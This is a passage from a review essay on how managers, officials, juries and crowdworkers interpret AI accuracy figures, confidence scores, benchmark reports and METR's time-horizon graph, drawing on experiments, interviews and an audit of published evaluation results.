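Disclosure was more useful in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024). Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. They earned money for picking the honest one, which random guessing would achieve a third of the time. After choosing, they saw the AI's choice and could switch to it. The language model GPT-4 had made all the AI's choices, and the researchers selected sets of five transcripts to create advisers with 20%, 40% or 60% accuracy. They told only some participants how accurate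 their adviser was.

People who used the 20%-accurate adviser without knowing its accuracy gave fewer correct answers than they had alone. Telling people the figure prevented this loss. The 60%-accurate adviser improved people's answers by a similar amount whether or not they knew its accuracy. With the 40%-accurate adviser, people who knew its accuracy did no better than they had alone, and people who didn't know it did slightly worse, though that drop could have been due to chance.

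Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people how accurate they expected the AI to be. People relied too much on weak advisers whose accuracy was not disclosed because they expected them to be more accurate. The 60% adviser was about as accurate as they expected, so they learned little from the figure. This evidence suggests that an accuracy figure helps most when it is much lower than readers assume. Vendors also have the least reason to publish the figure in that case.

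Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get no accuracy figure judge a model by how often it agrees with them in cases where they feel confident. The influence of this agreement changed once people saw information about the model's overall performance. A bare accuracy figure may therefore be better than what readers would otherwise use, which is a point against the view that numbers with little context leave people worse off than no number.

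### Comparing accuracy with the weather forecast

People may make poor use of an accuracy figure because they don't understand it. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether explaining the figure helps, with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone and then saw an AI system's recommendation. One group (87 people) saw only this recommendation. A second group (92) also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third (102) read this figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability with that of a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the protection of the AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19.

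Stating the system's accuracy made no significant difference. People got 54% of the decisions right without the figure and 55% with it, and the two groups followed the system about equally often. People given an analogy got 48% right, significantly fewer than the other two groups. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%.

The null result for the accuracy figure alone fits the speed-dating experiments, in which people told that accuracy was 70% behaved like people given no figure. He et al. add that even a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% in those experiments raised agreement only from about 75% to about 80%.

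He and colleagues think their participants overestimated their own ability and so followed the system too little. This is plausible, since 20 people who tried the cases without advice got only 43% right, but the researchers didn't ask participants how well they thought they were doing. Their breakdown of the mistakes also implies that participants' final decisions agreed with about 65% of the system's correct recommendations and about 80% of its wrong ones. Following the system more would have led participants to accept more of both.

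It's harder to explain why the analogies did harm. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies made people more aware of the risk of relying on the system. If so, people should have followed it less often, but the analogies didn't significantly reduce how often they did. Some participants also disagreed with the comparison. One who found that forecasts were usually wrong "thought the same of the system".

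Participants who knew the subject of an analogy well found it more useful and felt they understood the system better, but they didn't make better decisions. In a follow-up study, 248 people each saw all three analogies. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains (5.1 against 1.7 out of 6), but relied on the system about as much with both. This study had no group without an analogy, so it could not show whether analogies really lower accuracy. Familiar comparisons helped newspaper readers remember and estimate figures in the experiments on "perspectives", but there is no evidence here that they help people decide when to follow an AI system.

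### One average and many kinds of case

An accurate average can mislead people about individual cases. Suppose a company uses an AI system to check 1,000 invoices. The system gets 98% of the 800 routine invoices right and 58% of the 200 unusual ones, for an overall accuracy of 90%. An employee who treats every answer as 90% reliable will spend too much time reviewing routine invoices and miss many of the 84 mistakes among the unusual ones.

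People don't treat all mistakes alike when they judge a system from experience. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted sentences by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket. Some sentences were easy to classify ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), while others fitted both products. Three of the classifiers had 73% accuracy, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, another on difficult ones, and the third on sentences that nobody could classify with certainty.

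Participants judged the classifier that failed on easy sentences to be the least accurate, and the one that failed on impossible sentences to be the most accurate. Even a perfect classifier seemed less accurate if its test included difficult and impossible sentences. This can mislead a buyer during a trial, because staff who check an AI product's work will easily spot mistakes on easy cases but may miss mistakes on hard ones. The product that seems more accurate could therefore be the one whose errors staff miss.

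General-purpose language models make this problem larger because people use one system for many different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. They wrote the system's answers in advance to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants estimated its accuracy as they went along and decided each time whether to accept its answer.

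Participants carried their accuracy estimates over from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points in a person's final estimate for one task went with a first estimate 3 to 4 points higher for the next. Someone who thought the system was 95% accurate at grammar would therefore start the travel task with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher than someone who thought it was 65% accurate.

Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since a system that does one task well may be more likely to do another well. But people also changed their estimates by only about half as much as Bayes' theorem would require. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, people would typically lower it to about 70%. A buyer impressed by an AI product's writing may therefore expect too much of its calculations, and continue to do so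 after several mistakes.

Biswas and colleagues also cite a study by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. An evaluator who reports on several tasks could warn readers about large differences in the results, but these studies didn't test such warnings.

### Confidence in each prediction

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each prediction, the system's own estimate of how likely that prediction is to be correct. Users can decide which cases to check from these scores, but not from an average accuracy figure. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and showed them both average accuracy and confidence scores. The models had a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, got 55% or 95% of the first 20 cases right, and gave either low confidence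 scores (0.5 to 0.8) or high ones (0.8 to 1).

The table shows by how many standard deviations the higher value of each indicator raised four measures in the second half, after people had seen the model's results.

| Indicator | Belief that predictions are correct | Agreement | Switching to the model's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.56 | No effect found | No effect found | No effect found |
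| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

People who saw high confidence scores said the predictions were more likely to be right, but didn't follow them more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants may have repeated the score when stating their belief, because both used a scale from 0 to 1. If so, asking readers how reliable they think a system is may only show whether they have read the score.

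The experiment probably understates how useful confidence scores can be. Each participant saw only low or only high scores, and Hsee's experiments suggest that people struggle to judge a number with nothing to compare it to. The scores were also not very informative. For three of the four models, the correlation between confidence and correctness across the 40 cases was weak enough to be due to chance, so people lost little by ignoring the scores. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people did follow predictions more when the model was more confident.

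### Catching a language model's mistakes

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied newer systems and, unlike Yin and colleagues, measured whether people's final answers were right. In the first study, 27 people worked on visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They learned that the AI was about 76% accurate. On their own, they got 37% of the puzzles right, compared with 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their answers.

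The second study gave five groups of 20 people ten difficult puzzles each. One group had no AI help. Another saw only the AI's answer, and the other three also saw either a written explanation, a map of the important parts of the image, or the AI's probability for each possible answer. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. People without AI help solved 25% of the puzzles, while the four groups with help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between those four. None of the groups did appreciably better than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer.

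A third study, with 80 people, used logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and again six of the ten were correct. This table shows how often people accepted the AI's correct answers, and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

| Task and what people saw | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
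|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: answer and language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In every group, people accepted correct answers far more often than they corrected wrong ones. Blind trust may be only part of the reason, because correcting a mistake meant finding the right answer, and people working without help did that on only a quarter of the puzzles. Human checking is a weak safeguard when people can't do the task themselves, even if they understand the system's error rate well.

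On the LSAT questions, people who read the language model's explanations got 72.5% right, significantly more than any other group and more than the AI alone. Explanations may have worked better here than on visual puzzles because a reader can check a written argument step by step. It's less certain how much the explanations helped people catch mistakes. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting wrong answers, so one of the two may be a copying error. Even with the explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

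Probabilities didn't significantly help people with either task, but Cohen and colleagues calculated that a rule based on them would have improved accuracy on the visual puzzles. The rule would accept the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and keep the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% that people achieved by weighing the probabilities themselves. This was calculated afterwards from the same participants' answers, so the rule needs a test on new people and puzzles. If it works for them too, an evaluator could report how often a system is right above a given confidence level and how many cases fall below it. A manager could then decide which cases staff should handle, without expecting staff to interpret a probability each time.

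## Interviews and surveys of people who use evaluation results

Most participants in the experiments on stated accuracy were crowdworkers. Researchers have mostly used interviews to study how managers, officials and other professionals deal with evaluation results. Interviewees can describe real decisions, including which results they ignored and why. But they may be wrong about what would help them, and someone who misreads a score without noticing won't mention it.

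### Better, but good enough?

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used AI benchmarks at work or decided not to. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Most had technical jobs, though the group included a nurse and a venture capitalist.

All the interviewees used scores to compare models. A better score was often enough for the researchers, one of whom said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy needed to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job, which they couldn't learn from its lead over another model. A very low score could end a project, but a high score rarely led to a model's release. One software developer said they had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

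Benchmarks still influence some decisions. Hardy and colleagues labelled 10 transcript passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a result that influenced a decision, and only 2 as describing a result that had no influence. These are counts of passages, not people, and they include passages from the researchers interviewed.

One interviewee, an engineer who builds benchmarks for industry, gave the example of a firm deciding whether to rely on models that score 70% to 80% on a legal benchmark or wait until they reach 95% or 99%. He said the models are doing very well if people score about 60% on the same questions. He needed a comparison to interpret the scores, just as Hsee's students needed to know the range to judge Jane's exam score.

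Another engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people. If he is right, even the comparisons between models that the interviewees relied on can be misleading.

An interviewee who develops safety tests rarely reports a single number, because one measure often improves while another gets worse. He said this "drives a lot of the developers nuts", because they want one number to improve. Technical readers, too, can prefer a simpler result than the evidence supports.

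### Staff at the City of Amsterdam

Researchers at the City of Amsterdam interviewed 18 colleagues, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers, about choosing language models. According to *From Values to Benchmarks*, the interviewees, including technical staff, struggled to connect a leaderboard score with what it would mean for their own project. The technical staff didn't know specific benchmarks such as MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and found the scores hard to assess.

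The staff interviewed also said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the top-scoring model, even if another would work equally well in practice and suit the city better in other ways. Fuzzy-trace theory would predict this, because readers who don't know what 88% means can still see that it is more than 86%. But the staff were predicting their own behaviour, and the researchers didn't observe them making a choice.

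Some teams wanted more political guidance on choosing models for sensitive projects. An evaluator can't supply that, however clearly they present the scores.

The city also asked two groups what an evaluation should cover. Seven members of an internal advisory board rated ten values, and six of them gave inclusion the highest mark. Among 429 users of the city's own chatbot, quality and factual accuracy ranked far ahead of the other values, while inclusion and sustainability scored much lower than they had with the board. The researchers suggest that users may not be aware of the wider risks. The board's membership may also explain some of the difference, since the city had invited a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer to join. A summary that satisfied the board could leave out what users most wanted to know.

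In discussion, board members said they could accept a model that fails to answer, as long as it is honest about its limits. Two chatbots that each answer 80% of questions correctly get the same accuracy score, even if one admits that it doesn't know the rest and the other invents answers that would mislead residents. The researchers therefore decided to measure honesty separately from factual accuracy.

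### Specialists with the same complaint

Even people who work with AI every day can find scores hard to use, so lack of training is not the whole problem. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) describes interviews with people who build products on language models. Several looked at benchmarks or leaderboards when first choosing a model, and one used them to "narrow down my search". Another found them "bordering on useless" for their own purposes.

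In a survey reported in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), 82% of respondents said they had judged how well models worked by trying them on their own prompts or tasks. Respondents most often chose fit with their workflow and style as what benchmarks fail to measure. They often experiment with models, so they are probably more interested in them than the average office worker.

Some specialists don't know a particular benchmark, and a sentence giving the usual range of scores would help them as much as anyone. Others understand the score but doubt that it predicts how well the model will do on their task. Better wording can't remove that doubt, because the evaluator hasn't tested the model on that task.

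Expertise still affects what people do with an unclear result. Several of the product developers and researchers whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed built their own benchmarks, and others examined the model's answers by hand. A city official who can do neither has to rely on the vendor's figure, so the same unclear result may harm the official more.

### What vendors tell city governments

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. A privacy specialist's department was unsure how to read the metrics that vendors supplied, such as R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a model's predictions account for. If a program predicts how long road repairs will take, an R-squared of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of its predictions are right, and the city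 can't tell from it whether a typical prediction is off by two hours or two weeks.

Sometimes no official reads an evaluation. In some cities, purchasing rules apply only above a certain price, so employees can get free or cheap AI tools without the usual checks.

Many US governments now send vendors the AI FactSheet, a standard form with 23 open-ended questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, interviewed ten public-sector employees and nine vendors about the form and read 39 completed copies. Governments often wanted to use the answers to check products and assess risks, while vendors often saw the form as marketing or a low-risk obligation. The answers frequently lacked the detail about evaluation that a government would need for its decision.

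Vendors said little for reasons that included legal risk, competition and uncertainty about how readers would interpret their answers. A vendor that leaves out test conditions because officials might misunderstand them makes misreadings more likely, since the officials then have less information for interpreting the remaining figures.

The two studies share three authors, so they aren't fully independent. Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts, and their sample was mostly large cities. Kuehnert and colleagues recruited from members of the coalition behind the FactSheet and from agencies that were evaluating or using AI. Small towns with no privacy or AI staff may well find vendors' answers harder to interpret than these interviewees did.

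### Policy readers with little time

Reuel, Chim and colleagues interviewed people in early 2026 while developing a tool for presenting AI evaluations (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026). They report 12 interviews in some parts of the paper and 10 in others. All five interviewees who worked in policy said that policy readers need clear takeaways because they have limited time to piece together the technical details.

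This supports Schwartz and Waters' view that leaders often need the gist. However, three of the five run evaluations or lead evaluation teams at government agencies, so they were partly describing what other people need. The other two were a policy assistant in European Union politics and the head of policy at a non-profit. Reuel and colleagues also recruited through their own networks, and people who know the researchers may be more interested in evaluations than most officials.

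The policy interviewees wanted a takeaway, and all five also raised the question of whether the model's developer or an independent organisation had reported a result. Even a summary for hurried readers can answer that in a few words, such as "tested by the developer".

Readers who lack time and readers who lack technical knowledge need different things from a report. A busy statistician could use a short summary of a confusion matrix and check the details later if necessary, but an official who does not know what a false positive is would need an explanation, even with plenty of time to read, and that makes the report longer.

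*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) presents results from a larger survey, in which the Institute for Security and Technology asked people about AI's abilities and risks. An official's opinion of AI in general is little help in predicting how they would interpret a particular test result.

### Error rates in court

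Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in US public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford them. Thirteen were public defenders, and the others were technologists, a scientist and an expert in technology law. The interviews covered software that the government uses to convict people, such as face recognition, gunshot detectors and programs that analyse mixtures of several people's DNA.

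The DNA programs produce a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the DNA evidence if the defendant contributed to the mixture, divided by the probability of finding it if the defendant did not. One interviewee said that a ratio of 800 octillion, an 8 followed by 29 zeros, sounds like certainty to jurors who have no idea what the number means.

To get from the ratio to the odds that the defendant contributed, jurors have to multiply it by the odds before the DNA evidence:

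odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If a million other people were equally likely to have left the DNA, a ratio of one million brings the odds only to 1 to 1. A ratio of 800 octillion would make the odds very high even from that starting point, but only if the assumptions behind it are right. The analyst enters how many people contributed DNA and which two explanations to compare. A defence lawyer may want the alternative explanation to be that the DNA came from the defendant's brother, whose DNA is similar, instead of an unrelated stranger. Some interviewees complained that laboratories ran only the prosecution's version. The ratio also leaves out the chance that someone mixed up the samples, which is much greater than one in 800 octillion.

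Such a ratio is easy to state backwards. Jin and Salehi give an example in which the evidence is 5 billion times more likely if three unknown people contributed DNA than if the defendant and two unknown people did. As worded, this would help to clear the defendant, but they probably meant the reverse, because they present it alongside an incriminating DNA match of 1 in 5 billion.

Errors in face recognition can be defined in several ways because the program returns a list of possible matches. Suppose police run 100 searches for people who are all in the database. The right person comes first 70 times, appears lower in the top ten 20 times, and is missing from the top ten 10 times. The miss rate is 30% if only first place counts as a match and 10% if any place in the top ten does. The other names on each list may or may not count as false positives. An interviewee who wanted courts to discuss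 these definitions said that judges "get a little lost" in them.

The same interviewee thought jurors prefer "match, not a match" to a probability, which fits Reyna's claim that people start with the crudest distinction. But clearer numbers would remove only some of the obstacles the defenders described. They said that judges and jurors tend to see machines as objective, that many judges defer to police and prosecutors, and that some jurors trust DNA evidence because of television dramas. All the defenders considered expert witnesses crucial for explaining the software in court.

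Jin and Salehi didn't interview judges or jurors. Defenders argue against this evidence as part of their job and may attribute a judge's disagreement to poor understanding. Still, most of the German legal professionals in Hoffrage's experiment misread DNA statistics given as probabilities, so the difficulty is probably real. Jin and Salehi recommend that future studies include deliberation, since jurors discuss the evidence before they decide.

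### Members of Parliament and the missing base rate

In 2021–22, the Royal Statistical Society commissioned a survey of 101 British members of Parliament (MPs), partly to repeat a question that 97 MPs had answered in 2011 about the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses. The correct answer is 25%. Masters's *Behind the numbers* gives the MPs' results, and a second *Behind the numbers* article by Masters gives those of 2,001 UK adults. The table shows how many answered correctly.

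| Question | MPs, 2011 | MPs, 2021–22 | UK adults, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of two heads | 40% | 52% | 25% |
| Mean and mode of five dice rolls | Not asked | 64% and 63% | About 25% |
| Chance of having a virus after a positive test | Not asked | 16% | 15% |

The most common mistake on the coin question was to answer 50%. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports that 32% of MPs gave that answer in the later survey, down from 45% in 2011. Masters considers an improvement likely, but his interval for the rise in correct answers runs from −1 to 24 percentage points. The surveys also differed in format, since the 2011 survey was face to face and the later one was online.

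The virus question is closer to an AI evaluation. MPs read that 1 in 1,000 people without the virus test positive, and that they themselves had tested positive. They were asked for the chance that they had the virus, and could choose 99.9%, 99%, 1%, 0.01%, "not enough information to know" or "don't know". The correct answer was "not enough information to know", because the chance depends on how common the virus is and how many infections the test misses.

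Suppose the test misses no infections. About 99% of positive results are correct if 1 in 10 people has the virus, but only about 1% are correct if 1 in 100,000 has it. Two of the wrong options would therefore have been right at different infection rates. The request filter's precision similarly depends on how common harmful requests are.

If everyone had picked one of the six options at random, about 17% would have been correct. MPs did far better than the public on the coin question but about the same on this one, so being better at simple probability didn't seem to help them notice that the question lacked essential information. Readers have to notice the same kind of omission when a number is reported with little context. The survey may exaggerate the problem, because a list of percentages encourages people to choose one, and an MP making a real decision could ask an adviser.

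### Designers who leave out the accuracy figure

Product designers help decide whether users see an accuracy figure. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what the users of their AI products wanted to know. The interviewees discussed cards with different types of question and, if there was time, ranked them. They repeatedly put questions about performance at the bottom, especially for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions. They often put questions about why the AI made a particular prediction near the top.

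Many designers hesitated to show accuracy because lay users might not understand the number, and because a product might perform differently on users' own data than in the test. Some thought small differences in accuracy wouldn't matter, since users would have to check the output anyway. They also dismissed confidence scores, which left users unsure whether they could trust the system.

The experiments on stated accuracy partly support these designers, since the figure often made little difference. But it did protect people whose adviser was much less accurate than they expected. Designers who leave out accuracy because users rarely ask for it may withhold a warning from the people who most need one.

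Liao and colleagues found that designers did want to explain a system's limits. They suggested telling users whether it was good enough for a given purpose and what kinds of mistakes it made. One gave the example of doctors, who accept many false alarms because missing a tumour could change a patient's life. The Amsterdam staff and the benchmark engineer wanted something closer to this than to a bare percentage. But all 20 designers worked for one company and spoke for its users, who might have ranked the cards differently.

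The experiments with flow charts and gist summaries showed that users' preferences do not reliably show which format will help them. An evaluator could ask managers what they have to decide and what they need to know, rather than which of two reports they prefer. The evaluator could then give each report to different managers and compare their decisions.

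## Published evaluation reports and the METR time-horizon graph

City officials and policy staff told interviewers that evaluation results often reach them without the context they need. In an audit published in June 2026, Reuel and colleagues measured how much of that context is missing from the public record. They gathered about 102,000 results from leaderboards, the output of testing software and direct contributions. The results come from 30 organisations, cover 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and are stored in the database behind Evaluation Cards, the team's tool for presenting evaluations.

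### Settings, documentation and second opinions

A benchmark score often covers only one part of the benchmark. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests, when the score was for the advanced part of one version, MATH-500. They therefore counted each combination of model, benchmark, exact part and scoring rule separately. Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

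For most benchmarks, they looked for just two settings. Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, was missing for 93.9% of combinations. The maximum answer length was missing for 95.6%. This limit can matter a lot because a model that runs out of space before reaching its conclusion will usually get the question wrong. For agents, they also looked for the plan and limits of the test, and no result included either.

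A technical colleague checking a vendor's score needs to know the temperature, but a manager has little use for it. The 96.5% figure is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't repeat most results than that lay readers can't understand them.

The audit's measure of documentation is closer to what lay readers need. It covers 28 items of information about each benchmark, including its purpose, intended uses and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them, equivalent to 3 of the 28. Every benchmark came with a score and its type, but the items that would help a reader interpret the score were mostly missing.

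Reuel and colleagues probably make the documentation look worse than it is, because they took descriptions of benchmarks from an automated catalogue that had matching entries for only 211 of the 635. The designers of the other benchmarks may have explained their purpose and limits in a paper that the catalogue didn't cover. An official who sees only the leaderboard still lacks this context, but some of it exists and someone could add it easily.

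The last measure was how many parties had reported a result. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, often an outsider such as a leaderboard rather than the model's developer. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Reuel and colleagues give two figures for how often parties that had tested the same model disagreed. Scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with several parties, but in 51.9% of the 181 groups in which different organisations had reported the same metric. An official who saw only one of these figures would think that a second opinion either rarely or usually changes the result, depending on the figure. The second figure compares like with like, but it comes from few cases, and the 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance.

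Developers gave less information than outsiders. On 180 pairs that both had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6%. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they withheld details partly because readers might misinterpret them. METR's time-horizon graph is a useful test of that worry because METR publishes a great deal of context and people still misread the graph.

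### How METR turns test results into hours

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times, so it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.

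Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this with a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near 100% to near zero. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2 whatever the value of β, so the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and β is 1. Its chance of success is then 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes.

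METR also reports an 80% horizon from the same curve, but it doesn't publish one for 99%. A METR researcher who was a main author on the original 2025 paper estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. Even the 80% horizon can be misleading, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. If an agent improves on the hardest tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can get shorter, even though the agent is no worse at easy tasks.

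In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and refitting the curve to each one. The researcher said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The minutes in "4 hours 49 minutes" are therefore meaningless to a reader, and even the hours are uncertain. "About 5 hours, but possibly 2 or 20" would represent the uncertainty more accurately. Readers in the study by Nguyen and colleagues also remembered rounded figures better than precise ones.

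### Whose five hours

The hours in a time horizon are the time a human expert would need for a task. The most important misreading is that an AI with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The table lists this misreading and others that METR and its researcher have corrected.

| Misreading | Correction |
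|---|---|
| The AI can work alone for that long | The time is how long a person needs for the task |
| It can do anything a person can do in that time | The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| It can do that many hours of an experienced employee's work | The people METR timed knew little about the project, like a new hire or a freelancer |
| A manager can hand over any shorter task | Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more |
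| Twice the horizon means twice as much automation | Failures on longer tasks may take more human labour to put right |
| A thousand one-hour maths problems make a 1,000-hour task | They are a one-hour task done a thousand times |

These mistakes can change a decision. Suppose a company has ten programming tasks that resemble METR's and would each take a freelancer five hours. A manager who thinks the AI can work unattended for five hours may expect ten finished tasks. The manager should expect about five, and someone has to check all ten to find out which ones succeeded. If checking takes an hour per task and staff redo the failures by hand, the company spends 10 + 25 = 35 hours, compared with 50 without the AI. If checking takes three hours per task, it spends 55 hours, which is more than without the AI. The time horizon doesn't include checking time, so even a manager who reads it correctly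 can't tell from it alone whether the AI will save work.

Like the 60% success rate of the agent that prepares weekly reports, the "50%" in a time horizon could mean that the model succeeds on half of the tasks or that it has a 50% chance of succeeding on each one. METR says the truth is in between. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that repeats the same task every week would want to know which of these groups that task falls into.

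The type of work makes an even bigger difference. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. At that ratio, an agent with a five-hour horizon for programming would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes for clicking through web forms, which may be closer to the work a city office wants the agent to do.

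### Misreadings in print

Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* contains the main misreading, even though it first explains correctly that a competent human would need about an hour for a task with a one-hour time horizon. The next paragraph says that METR asks "How long can the model keep working on its own?", and a caption calls the measure "autonomous task duration". The writer took the wrong gist from a definition they had stated correctly, as Reyna's theory would allow.

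In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complains about a different error. Social media posts about METR's paper claimed that its findings apply to tasks in general, which the paper itself doesn't claim. He writes that none of the posts he saw considered that a graph about software might not apply to other kinds of thinking.

The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's own staff, as telling MIT Technology Review that "people are reading too much into the graph".

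Some disputes about the graph come from disagreement over whether fast AI progress is good, not from misreading the measure, so a clearer graph wouldn't settle them. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls the graph a "Rorschach test", because optimists have used it to argue that human-level AI is close and people worried about safety have used it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Both groups take it to show very fast progress.

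Two people can understand the same number correctly and still make opposite decisions, because they need different success rates. A comment on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes a system that succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time. This is transformative for a researcher who checks every output and throws away the failures, but a disaster for a company that sends the output directly to customers.

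### An intuitive unit

METR meant the time horizon to be easy to understand, and one of its researchers calls it an "intuitive measure of AI capability compared to humans". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, considers measuring difficulty in human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

A time horizon is easier to interpret in one respect, because it uses a familiar unit. Hsee's students couldn't tell whether 1,200 was a good exam score, but most people know roughly how much work fits into five hours. METR can also use time to put models from different years on one scale, including older ones that could only do tasks that take a person seconds.

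But a familiar unit can make a reader feel sure about the wrong quantity. Hours next to a machine's name usually describe how long its battery lasts or how long it can run without maintenance, so a reader may take "Claude Opus 4.5: 4 hours 49 minutes" to mean something similar. A score of 52.4% may at least make them realise that they don't know what it means, but a number of hours gives no such warning. Scharrer and colleagues similarly found that readers became more confident in their own judgement when a text was easy.

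The unit is one possible explanation for this misreading. Another is the complexity of METR's measures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review attributes the misinterpretations to this complexity. If that is right, a simpler account of the method might help. But if the unit misleads readers, they would still misread the number however well METR explained it, and METR would have to change the label, for example to "succeeds at half of programming tasks that take a person about five hours".

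Examples from books and social media don't show which of these explanations is right, because all the readers saw the same measure with the same label. To find out what would have prevented the misreading, researchers would have to randomly assign readers to see different labels, then ask those readers whether they would leave an agent unattended.

The examples also can't show how common the misreading is, because people who understood the graph had less reason to write something that METR or Marcus would notice. The METR researcher reports seeing misinterpretations often, but with this much attention on the work, he would see many even if only a small share of readers were confused. The examples also don't show how much damage the misreading does, since nobody in them made a purchase or wrote a rule because of it.

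### Longer horizons and less certain numbers

The graph has become harder to interpret as models have improved. Cotra reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long people need to complete them.

METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and recalculated its results, but the new set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

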